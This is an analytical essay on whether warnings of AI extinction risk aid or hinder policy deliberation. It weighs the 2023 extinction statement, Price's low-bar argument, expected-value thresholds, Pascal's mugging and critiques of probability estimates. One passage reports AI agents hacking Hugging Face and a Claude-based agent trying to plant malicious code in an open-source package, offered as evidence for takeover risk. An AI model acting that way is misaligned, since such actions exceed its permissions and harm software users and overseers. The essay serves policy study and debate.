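# Does Abstract, High-Stakes Reasoning About AI Risk Help or Hinder Public and Policy Deliberation?

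## The dispute and its terms

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, which covers very large-scale harm whether or not humanity would recover. Scholars discussed the idea for years, mostly among themselves. In 2023, amid the excitement over ChatGPT, heads of AI companies and senior politicians began to warn about it in public. A second dispute then developed alongside the one over whether the warning is true. It is about whether such warnings help or hinder citizens and officials in making sensible decisions about AI.

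On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble, the organisers wrote that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might "open up discussion". They added in the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the harms people already feel from AI also need attention.

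At 22 words, the statement can attract people who reach the same conclusion for different reasons, but it leaves those reasons out. It also doesn't explain how extinction would happen, how likely it is, or what governments should do. OpenAI's Sam Altman had criticized an earlier open letter for lacking technical nuance. In that letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance.

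Two weeks earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had urged readers to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to immediate harms, meaning those AI already causes or is about to cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job loss. In late June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply by the philosopher Huw Price. The editorial also compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by drawing investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price thinks this position is close to reckless, because the greater the possible loss, the less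 likely a danger has to be before it deserves to be taken seriously.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, found five complaints in that summer's replies: that the risks are speculative, that the warnings divert attention from real harms, that companies use them to avoid regulation, that they keep society from enjoying AI's benefits, and that they feed hype. Only the first directly concerns whether the danger is real. Someone could believe in the danger and still think that the warnings feed hype or that companies use them to avoid regulation. Much of the confusion since 2023 comes from treating these complaints as a single objection.

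The dispute resumed with greater intensity in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, posted that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the post passed 150 million views and that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. A Pentagon official dismissed the claim as a doom loop. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. By October, the economist Tim Harford was calling p(doom), the informal name for a person's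 probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). The dispute continued into late November, when the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

### Abstract and high-stakes

Abstract reasoning starts from general premises about intelligence, goals or technology, without reference to a specific system, event or measured frequency. High-stakes reasoning concerns outcomes on the scale of a catastrophe, up to and including extinction. Critics often call warnings of extinction both abstract and extreme, but an argument can have either property without the other.

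The blogger Scott Alexander combines real systems with a general premise in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, until sooner or later the models surpass human beings. He names the systems only to illustrate a trend, and his argument depends mainly on the general premise that the trend will continue. Concluding that this would lead to disaster requires further premises about what such a system would aim at and whether people could stop it, and those are usually just as general.

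Asteroid impact has stakes as high as those of AI risk, but estimating its probability requires very little abstraction. Astronomers can combine the record of past impacts with the physics of orbits to produce an estimate that others can check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) and call it an exception that exists only because the system is purely physical. Their example of ordinary risk estimation, car insurance, is concrete and has low stakes. The insurer looks up accidents among similar drivers in the same city, and its business would survive even if another set of records would have changed the estimate by 20 per cent. An official reasons abstractly about a low-stakes question when he argues that a small charge on plastic bags will reduce their use because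 people buy less of what costs more, without looking at any town that has tried it.

Warnings vary in how abstract they are, and a warning can become less abstract over time. At a conference in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said that he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, citing Business Insider, reports that he pointed to OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to a British government test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to put malicious code into an open-source software package. These are specific systems and events, but the argument from them to a takeover still depends on general premises about how such behaviour grows with ability.

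Academic writing on the subject tends to be abstract. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found almost none that discussed the chips, money or institutions on which an uncontrollable system would depend. Most papers treated AI as a free-standing agent whose abilities simply increase. The reviewers searched in September 2024 and left out blogs and books, where much of the argument takes place, so the finding describes the journals better than the whole debate.

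People can therefore object to abstract reasoning about AI risk without objecting to discussion of high stakes. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety specialist at OpenAI, complains that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, summarising WIRED, reports her own warning that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. Few warnings short of extinction are graver, and this one concerns a specific use that engineers can inspect before anyone approves it.

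### Four tests of whether a warning helps

Deliberation is the exchange of reasons by which citizens or officials decide what to do together. Publicity alone is not enough, because a message can reach everyone without giving them a reason. Whether a warning helps or hinders deliberation depends on the effect in question, and at least four effects should be tested separately.

- Accuracy: do people who hear the warning end up with beliefs closer to the truth? Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the ordinary way, but one can check whether listeners learn what present systems do and where experts disagree.
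- Attention: does it go where it should? The computer scientist Mark Riedl, whom Sætra and Danaher cite, argues that research money and attention are limited, and that a focus on existential threats implies that other harms are not happening or do not matter. The distraction hypothesis is the factual claim behind this worry: that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its immediate harms.
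- Contestability: can others examine the reasons and dispute them? Narayanan and Kapoor observe that someone who quotes odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, while a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability owes one to the public. They rest this on public justification, the requirement that the state give citizens reasons they could reasonably accept for limiting their freedom. A government that restricts the open release of AI models has to be able to tell the people who lose by it why they should.
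- Fitting action: does anyone then do something that suits the size and kind of the risk? Doing too much fails this test as surely as doing too little. Critics turned it on the signatories themselves in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply that appeared the day after the statement. If industry leaders believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the reply ran, they should shut down their data centres at once.

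A message can do well on one of these and badly on another. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world's economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. The danger was real and anyone could dispute the figures. Governments still did not prepare, and abstraction was not the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), attributes the failure to voters, who seem to reward spending on relief but not on preparedness.

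The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is a harder case because the right people did listen for a while. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had foreseen months earlier that the seals might fail. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours for a delay, and their managers at first recommended one. NASA officials objected, the managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Price tells the story as a lesson in how not to treat a safety team. It also shows that the people in charge can examine a sound warning, find no good reason to reject it, and still not act on it.

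The September 2026 warnings, by contrast, won enormous attention, whether or not it was deserved, but offered little to examine. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* recounts that when Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer "Wow". A bare percentage invites that reply because it contains no premise to question. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher instead sets out the worry in numbered steps, starting with the claim that humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, since no barrier in principle prevents it and nobody should by default expect a social or political one. A reader who does expect such a barrier can dispute that step. The argument may be false, and it is as abstract as a percentage, but it is far easier to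 contest.

The *Nature* editorial is also open to criticism. It pointed readers to real harms, but the passages Price quotes address whether the larger danger is real mainly by describing who gains from the warning, and a warning that profits technology firms may still be true.

### Dismiss it, give it priority, or do both

Three broad positions recur. People in the dismissive camp want less talk of extreme risk, for quite different reasons, though none of those cited here thinks AI is harmless. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that the debate over existential risk does not seem to be "making us any smarter" and crowds out careful study of what governments and criminals could do with AI. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, also argues in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that forecasts of doom do more harm than good. Narayanan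 and Kapoor accept that the warnings are sincere but consider them wrong and counterproductive.

Those who want to prioritize extreme risk reply that its uncertainty is no reason to set it aside. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the idea that "speculative" risks can be separated from other risks and treated differently.

Others would pursue both concerns together. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent an extinction threat. Sætra and Danaher develop the approach in the most detail, drawing on corporate risk management. Companies use a risk matrix to chart each danger by likelihood and impact. On Sætra and Danaher's tentative chart, runaway AI that ends in extinction has low likelihood and very high impact, while bias and discrimination have extremely high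 likelihood and lower impact. Managers then follow two principles. Proportionality means matching effort to the level of risk, and alignment means considering all the risks together so that measures against one fit with measures against another. In their example, one executive at a chemicals company worries about spills and another about the long-term survival of a carbon-heavy business, and a competent board plans for both.

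Placing a risk on the chart doesn't commit anyone to drastic measures. The standard options are to tolerate the risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. One could accept the Center for AI Safety's warning and still tolerate the risk for now, whereas the Future of Life Institute's letter called for temporary termination. The chart also lets the two sides debate Riedl's worry about scarce attention, by asking how scarce it is and whether there are enough resources for both kinds of risk.

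The proposal helps most with contestability, because it requires each party to state likelihood, impact and response separately. It helps much less with accuracy, because the parties disagree about where to place runaway AI on the likelihood axis. Hubinger's figure would not put it in the low column, where Sætra and Danaher tentatively placed it three years earlier.

Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse the exercise. On one view, choosing which risks to discuss is already a political act that favours some people's fears over others'. The linguist Emily Bender has said that those who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of people who work on present harms, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link the concern about extinction to an ideology grounded in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that a shared chart would win such critics over, and ask instead that everyone evaluate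 each risk separately from the politics of discussing it. That seems right, since one can ask how likely a loss of control is without first settling who benefits from raising it. But two parties who agreed on every position on the chart could still disagree about what to do, because the chart does not determine how to weigh a small chance of human extinction against a smaller harm that is nearly certain.

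## Why high stakes can justify attention at low probability

Sætra and Danaher's chart leaves the weighing open. Price sums up his view of it as "big bang, low bar", meaning that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which it deserves attention. He thinks good safety practice in aviation or medicine already reflects this. He also thinks commentators forget it, partly because it has no stock phrase like "correlation is not causation", which reminds them of a different mistake.

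### The argument from unequal errors

Price's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who decide under uncertainty are responsible for what happens if they are wrong.
2. Where one error would cost far more than the opposite error, whoever risks the costlier one should carry the heavier burden of proof.
3. Dismissing a real danger of extinction would cost far more than taking an unreal one seriously.
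4. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside must therefore show, to a very high standard, that it is unreal.
5. Nobody has met that standard. There are major AI researchers on both sides, and Price doubts that those who dismiss the danger have allowed for the chance that they are mistaken.

He concludes that people should be sceptical of confident dismissals, even when they come from experts.

The philosopher Heather Douglas links responsibility to the consequences of error. She compares an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors try hard to avoid false negatives, which means dismissing a real danger, so they test many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy. Courts let some guilty people go because they try hard to avoid convicting the innocent, a false positive in which they act against a danger that isn't real. Both institutions demand more proof for the conclusion that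 would do more damage if wrong.

After the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers told the investigating commission that they had aimed for a catastrophic failure in only 1 launch in 100,000. NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. If each of the seven lives aboard is valued at $10 million, close to the figure US agencies use, the expected loss of life per launch is $700 on the managers' figure and $700,000 on the engineers'. With seven lives at stake, whether a precaution that removed the risk for $100,000 a launch would be worth buying depends on which probability is right.

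The same thousandfold disagreement about probability matters much less when eight billion lives are at stake. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everyone is an expected loss of $800 billion, and a 1 in 100 chance is one of $800 trillion. Even the lower figure would justify considerable effort, which is why Price thinks a risk can deserve attention even at a very low probability.

Price goes further when he asks what level of safety to aim for. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species, and infers that the bar for taking the risk seriously is extremely low. But the level of risk a society should accept from a technology depends on what the technology offers in return, while the case for investigating a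 risk depends mostly on how much effort that takes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, recalls a surprising result from his earlier work: if AI also makes people live longer, relatively large risks of extinction can be worth taking. Even if that result is doubtful, the aviation figure doesn't settle how much risk to accept.

Price has an interest in this question, since he used to be academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, according to a note to an earlier essay by Price and Connelly. Readers can check most steps of his argument for themselves, though the judgement about whose expertise counts is harder for outsiders to check.

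### Watching, researching and restricting

The most disputable premise is that taking a danger seriously has little downside if the danger turns out not to be real. That depends on what "seriously" means, and Price's argument could support at least three conclusions of very different strength.

- Keep watch. Someone tracks what AI systems can do, collects reports of accidents, and listens to researchers who are worried. If the danger is unreal, society has wasted some salaries.
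- Spend on research. Governments pay people to find out how likely a disaster is and how to prevent one. If the danger is unreal, those people could have been working on something else.
- Restrict development. Governments forbid or delay certain systems. If the danger is unreal, people have lost money, freedom and perhaps medical treatment for nothing.

The argument very strongly supports keeping watch, which is close to what Price recommends. In his paper, he asks for a research community that covers both short-term and long-term risks and for journals and academies to stop dismissing the long-term ones, but he does not argue for a ban.

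Douglas's examples give reasons both for and against restricting development on weak evidence. An emergency room accepts many false positives when the consequence is a blood test, but it does not operate on everyone with chest pain. Like a court's sentence, a restriction on development takes something from identifiable people who may have done no harm, so they can fairly ask for stronger evidence than a monitoring programme would need. Someone who opposes a moratorium because the risk is too speculative may therefore agree with everything Price says about attention.

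### A threshold for action

Expected value, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed over all outcomes, gives a simple way to compare the three. Let p be the probability of the disaster, r the share of that risk a policy would remove, L the loss if the disaster happens, and C the cost of the policy. The policy is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C.

For illustration, valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each makes L equal to $80 quadrillion. If the policy costs $100 billion and removes 1 per cent of the risk, r × L is $800 trillion. The policy is then worth its cost if p exceeds $100 billion divided by $800 trillion, which is 0.0125 per cent, or 1 in 8,000. Someone could be 99.98 per cent sure that AI will not kill everyone and still have reason to support the policy.

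The $80 quadrillion figure for L is hundreds of times what the world economy produces in a year, but nobody would have to pay that much. It is based on what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agencies look at what people pay for slightly safer products, such as bicycle helmets, or at the extra wages they demand for slightly riskier jobs. If people typically pay $1,000 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. At the threshold, the policy lowers each person's risk of death by 1.25 in a million, and each person would pay $12.50 under the rule.

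The result depends heavily on the inputs, however.

| Change to the example | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% |
| Average value of a life is $1 million | 0.125% |
| Policy removes 0.01% of the risk | 1.25% |
| Policy costs $10 trillion | 1.25% |

The value of a life should probably be lower than $10 million, because that figure is American and people in poorer countries have less to spend on safety. The cost could reach $10 trillion if, for example, a delay held back treatments that would have saved a million lives. High stakes lower the probability needed to justify a policy, but if the policy is expensive or ineffective, that probability can go back up by a factor of a hundred.

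Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They project that the measures would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade, and judge that they would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the measures would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even without counting foreigners or anyone born later.

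The estimate that the measures would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of this calculation. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. If the reduction were about 0.06 points, the package would only break even. AI safety and governance account for a small part of the cost, at most $10 billion, and pandemic measures take up most of the rest. On their assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it averted a catastrophe in about 1 world in 65,000, which is a very easy test for a research programme to pass.

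Jones considers AI alone and arrives at much larger sums. He starts from official figures, which put the value to an American of avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death at $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. In his baseline model, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over a decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years.

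That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the value he places on a life. The spending reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000 per person. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, based on his figure of $85,000 for GDP per person. The model seems to compare the cost of one year of spending with the risk reduction from ten. The same problem would affect his simulations, in which the average recommendation is 8.1 per cent of GDP.

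Jones's simpler starting calculation is sounder. A programme costing 0.1 per cent of GDP a year for a decade would cost each American about $850 in total. It would be worth that if it lowered the risk of death by 0.0085 percentage points, less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Jones also acknowledges that spending nothing is best in a third of his simulated cases, either because the risk is very small or because money does little to reduce it. With his baseline assumptions about effectiveness, a risk of 0.1 per cent is too low to justify any spending, even though it is about twelve times the reduction needed in the first calculation and the model leans towards spending.

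### When a policy might make things worse

All these calculations assume that the policy reduces the risk, so that r is positive. People disagree about whether some of the most discussed AI policies reduce risk.

Suppose a government considers slowing AI development. On one theory, this gives researchers more time to make the systems safe and cuts the risk by 2 per cent of its present level. On another, it raises the risk by 2.5 per cent. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which faster growth may be safer, because society spends less time advanced enough to be in danger but too poor to protect itself. Restrictions might also raise the risk, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

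An official who gives the first theory 60 per cent credence and the second 40 per cent should expect the policy to reduce the risk by 0.2 per cent, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.2. With credence split equally, the official should expect the policy to increase the risk by 0.25 per cent. The expected effect is zero at a credence of about 56 per cent in the first theory.

If p is 1 per cent and L is $80 quadrillion, the expected loss is $800 trillion. The policy is then worth $1.6 trillion at 60/40 and does $2 trillion of harm at 50/50. Doubling the stakes doubles both figures, and no value of L makes the policy beneficial at 50/50. An advocate who answers doubts about a restriction by repeating that everyone's life is at stake gives a reason to care whether the restriction helps, but no reason to think it does, since an opponent can make the same appeal.

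This is the main limit on Price's argument. Of his three possible conclusions, it most weakens the case for restrictions, and it can even strengthen the case for research. If the official in this example could learn which theory is true before deciding, she would adopt the policy only when it helps. At 50/50 credence, that gives an expected risk reduction of 1 per cent, worth $8 trillion. If she had to decide without knowing, she would sensibly leave the policy alone and gain nothing. Larger stakes do favour research, because they make it more valuable to find out which theory is true. But the research has to be able to tell the theories apart and finish in time, and some research could also speed up the developments people are worried about.

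Shulman and Thornley similarly concede that experts disagree about what the nuclear weapons treaties and safeguards on their list would do. They still think people can broadly agree that nuclear risk should get more investigation and funding.

### Pascal's mugging

One could also accept that the policy would help but object to multiplying p by L, because if an enormous L can make up for a tiny p, anyone can justify any demand by inventing a large enough disaster.

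*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a robber who has forgotten his gun. He asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and promises to bring back ten times its contents tomorrow. When Pascal refuses, the robber raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal replies that he believes the bigger promise even less than the smaller one. The robber then claims to have magical powers that can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has such powers and will use them to keep his word at about 1 in 10 quadrillion, and he values the ten livres in his wallet at one happy day. The robber offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal can expect to gain about 100 happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one. Pascal can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

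Bostrom credits the name "Pascal's mugging" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had discussed the problem in 2007. The robber explicitly offers only finite rewards, so the usual objections to Pascal's wager do not help. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a pub and replaces the magic with claims about the long-term future. A stranger who wants a free pint can point out that small everyday acts have some infinitesimal probability of affecting what becomes of humanity.

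Pascal's first reply to the robber suggests one defence, which is to let belief fall at least as fast as the promise grows. Another is to ask what other hypotheses would make the same demand. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), a paper on speculative dangers connected with new physics, takes the second approach. It calls for confident bounds on both probability and impact, and a survey of rival hypotheses for which the product of the two is as large or larger, before anyone is swayed by that product. Without the survey, there is no reason to pay the first robber rather than the next. The author still thinks that credences a thousand times lower than his own would justify research, unless the mugging problem turns out to require a drastic discount.

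### Fanaticism and its alternatives

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good is better than a guaranteed modest good. Most people recoil from this view, but Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting it is worse than accepting it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is so hard to avoid.

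In their version, a dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, which looks like an excellent trade. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering trades that each multiply the reward by ten and lower the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years with less than a 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working, and he dies that night.

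Every theory has to accept one of three implausible conclusions about this story. It can endorse every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It can reject some trade no matter how much the devil adds to the reward, which they call timidity. Or it can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means that a series of improvements need not add up to an improvement. Maximizing expected value is reckless unless there is an upper limit to how good an outcome can be.

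Timidity can have implausible consequences, even though it sounds sensible. Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. They then improve the rescue so that, if it goes ahead, it saves 10,000 people, except in a one-in-a-hundred malfunction, when it saves 999. That is surely better. After a thousand such improvements, the rescue has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an enormous number of people, but saves nobody in a malfunction. A timid theory may have to deny that this is better than the original plan, although every step was an obvious improvement.

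Timid theories can also make today's choices depend on events that no one can influence. If goodness has a ceiling, then how much it matters to help people now depends on how much good exists or has existed elsewhere, including in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson counts this among the costs of rejecting fanaticism, and returns to it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* to answer objections from the philosophers Russell and Goodsell.

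The paradox shows that ignoring tiny probabilities has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that a finance minister should pay the mugger. Recklessness has serious drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it leads to an obsession with infinite payoffs, so that any chance of one, however slight, outweighs every finite good. They also don't claim that people must always choose the option that a theory ranks highest.

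Ignoring very small probabilities is called Nicolausian discounting, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The problem is that the probability of an outcome depends on how specifically one describes it. "AI kills everyone" might have a probability of 1 per cent, but "AI kills everyone with an engineered virus on a particular Tuesday in 2031" has a far lower one, as does every other version that detailed. An official who ignored everything below 1 in a million could therefore ignore the whole danger by dividing it into sufficiently detailed versions.

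Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying it to the extremes of the range of outcomes. One adds up the probabilities of the worst outcomes and, only if the total is below the threshold, ignores those outcomes except to break ties. Under this version, one could not dismiss a 1 per cent risk of extinction, but the rule remains timid and somebody must still choose the threshold.

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a limited use of it, for cases where officials cannot assign probabilities, one outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding that outcome does not require giving up too much. He has also long criticized broad versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. Both acting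 and not acting usually carry risks, so a principle that forbids risk would rule out both.

For AI, maximin has the same problem as expected value, but worse. If allowing development could end in extinction on one theory, and restricting it could end in extinction on another, both options have the same worst result and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. An official using expected value could at least say that one theory is more likely. Maximin also offers no protection against a mugger who threatens disaster, who does not need to be even slightly believable because maximin does not take probability into account. It works best for cheap precautions that nobody thinks could themselves cause a catastrophe, of which monitoring is the clearest example.

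### Is the probability tiny?

Price discusses Pascal's mugging only briefly. He grants that a low bar might seem to prohibit almost anything, and says that in practice people will have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. But he thinks the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities researchers claim are "very far from tiny".

That describes the claims accurately. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Bostrom's alley example has no comparable estimate. If a reader gives a 5 per cent estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, the resulting probability is still 0.05 per cent, which is four times the threshold in the $100 billion example.

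The reply has two weaknesses. First, it relies on the probabilities people claim, and a mugger can claim 10 per cent as easily as 1 in a quadrillion. Only the evidence and expertise behind the researchers' figures can distinguish them from the mugger's. Second, critics dispute how much weight policymakers can give those figures.

The other weakness is that a decision depends on the chance that a particular policy prevents the disaster, which is p × r, the probability of the disaster times the share of that risk the policy removes. If the risk is 5 per cent, a national programme that removes a hundredth of it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing the disaster, which no ordinary safety regulator would call negligible. A single grant that removes a millionth of it has a 1 in 20 million chance. The grant may still be good value, since it costs much less, but someone who discounts small probabilities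 could dismiss it while supporting the programme. Whether AI risk is a case of "tiny probabilities" therefore depends partly on who is deciding and how much of the risk they can remove.

Price's reply also changes the argument he is defending. If the probability really is 5 per cent, nobody needs a special principle about low bars, because a 1 in 20 chance of death would alarm anyone. If it is 1 in a quadrillion, the principle would justify attention to too many far-fetched dangers. The principle is most useful between these extremes, for someone who thinks the danger improbable, perhaps 1 in 1,000, and is inclined to stop thinking about it for that reason. Many educated sceptics are in this position, and Price has a good argument that they should keep paying attention.

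### Where the distant future comes in

So far L has counted only people alive today, about eight billion, so a mugger can't keep raising L to offset a falling p. Under the rule, even a $100 billion policy that removed the whole danger would not be worth adopting if the probability were below about 1 in 800,000.

That floor nearly disappears if one counts the people who might live later. Bostrom has suggested that, because humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one per cent might be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. This implies roughly 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Valuing each of them at the same $10 million lowers the threshold for the $100 billion policy from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 10 billion. Almost any story about extinction would then be enough to justify the policy, and the comparison with Pascal's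 mugging becomes fair.

Even in ordinary economic models, how far ahead one looks can matter a great deal. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate what a benevolent planner would give up to avoid extinction. Even for a long-run risk they describe as almost negligible, the planner would forgo a substantial share of consumption, particularly if the planner is patient and AI makes the economy grow quickly, since both conditions make the future count for more.

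The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the astronomical figures. He argues that the pessimism of those who warn of extinction undermines the high value they place on preventing it, because the higher the danger in later centuries, the less future there is to save now. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is then 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to four. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to five. One extra century is worth a lot, but far less than a billion years. Thorstad also thinks that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports.

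Defenders of the large figures can answer that the present is an unusually dangerous time, and that the risk will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives it. Thorstad replies that the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for a very long time, and he finds little reason to expect that. The disagreement matters to arguments that rest on future generations, but not to the 0.0125 per cent threshold, Shulman and Thornley's calculations for living Americans, or Price's argument, which relies only on the eight billion people alive now.

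Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving out the distant future. They say the argument from future generations "overshoots", because a government that accepted it would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and would lose most citizens' support. They want public spending on catastrophes to follow ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which uses what living people are willing to pay for their own safety. Projects that mainly benefit the far future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization, would get public money only to the extent that present citizens want to pay for them.

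## Whether estimates of extinction risk can carry policy weight

Cost-benefit analysis requires a probability, and the calculations above either assume one or rely on someone's judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no one has an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI that is reliable enough for governments to use. They returned to the claim in 2026 under the same title with "still" added.

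Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They agree that people can put probabilities on unique events, and they don't mind academics or companies forecasting extinction. They object when a government relies on such a forecast to restrict what people may do.

### Three ways to support a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. A forecaster can count similar cases, calculate from a model, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

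Estimating a probability by counting past cases requires a reference class, the set of cases to count. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these helps much in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that extinction by AI differs from other events only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but also belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is much harder to match with past cases.

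Asteroids are their exception, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to impacts so large and rare that nobody has seen one. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

The same method works much worse when the danger comes from people. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths follows a regular curve, and extends the curve to the death of everyone on Earth. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years, but titotal advises readers not to take the result very seriously. The trend holds over a thousandfold range of deaths, and reaching extinction means extending it by another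 factor of ten million. If the curve bent very slightly downwards, the answer could be a thousand times smaller. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and those deaths involve present systems, not the future ones that worry people.

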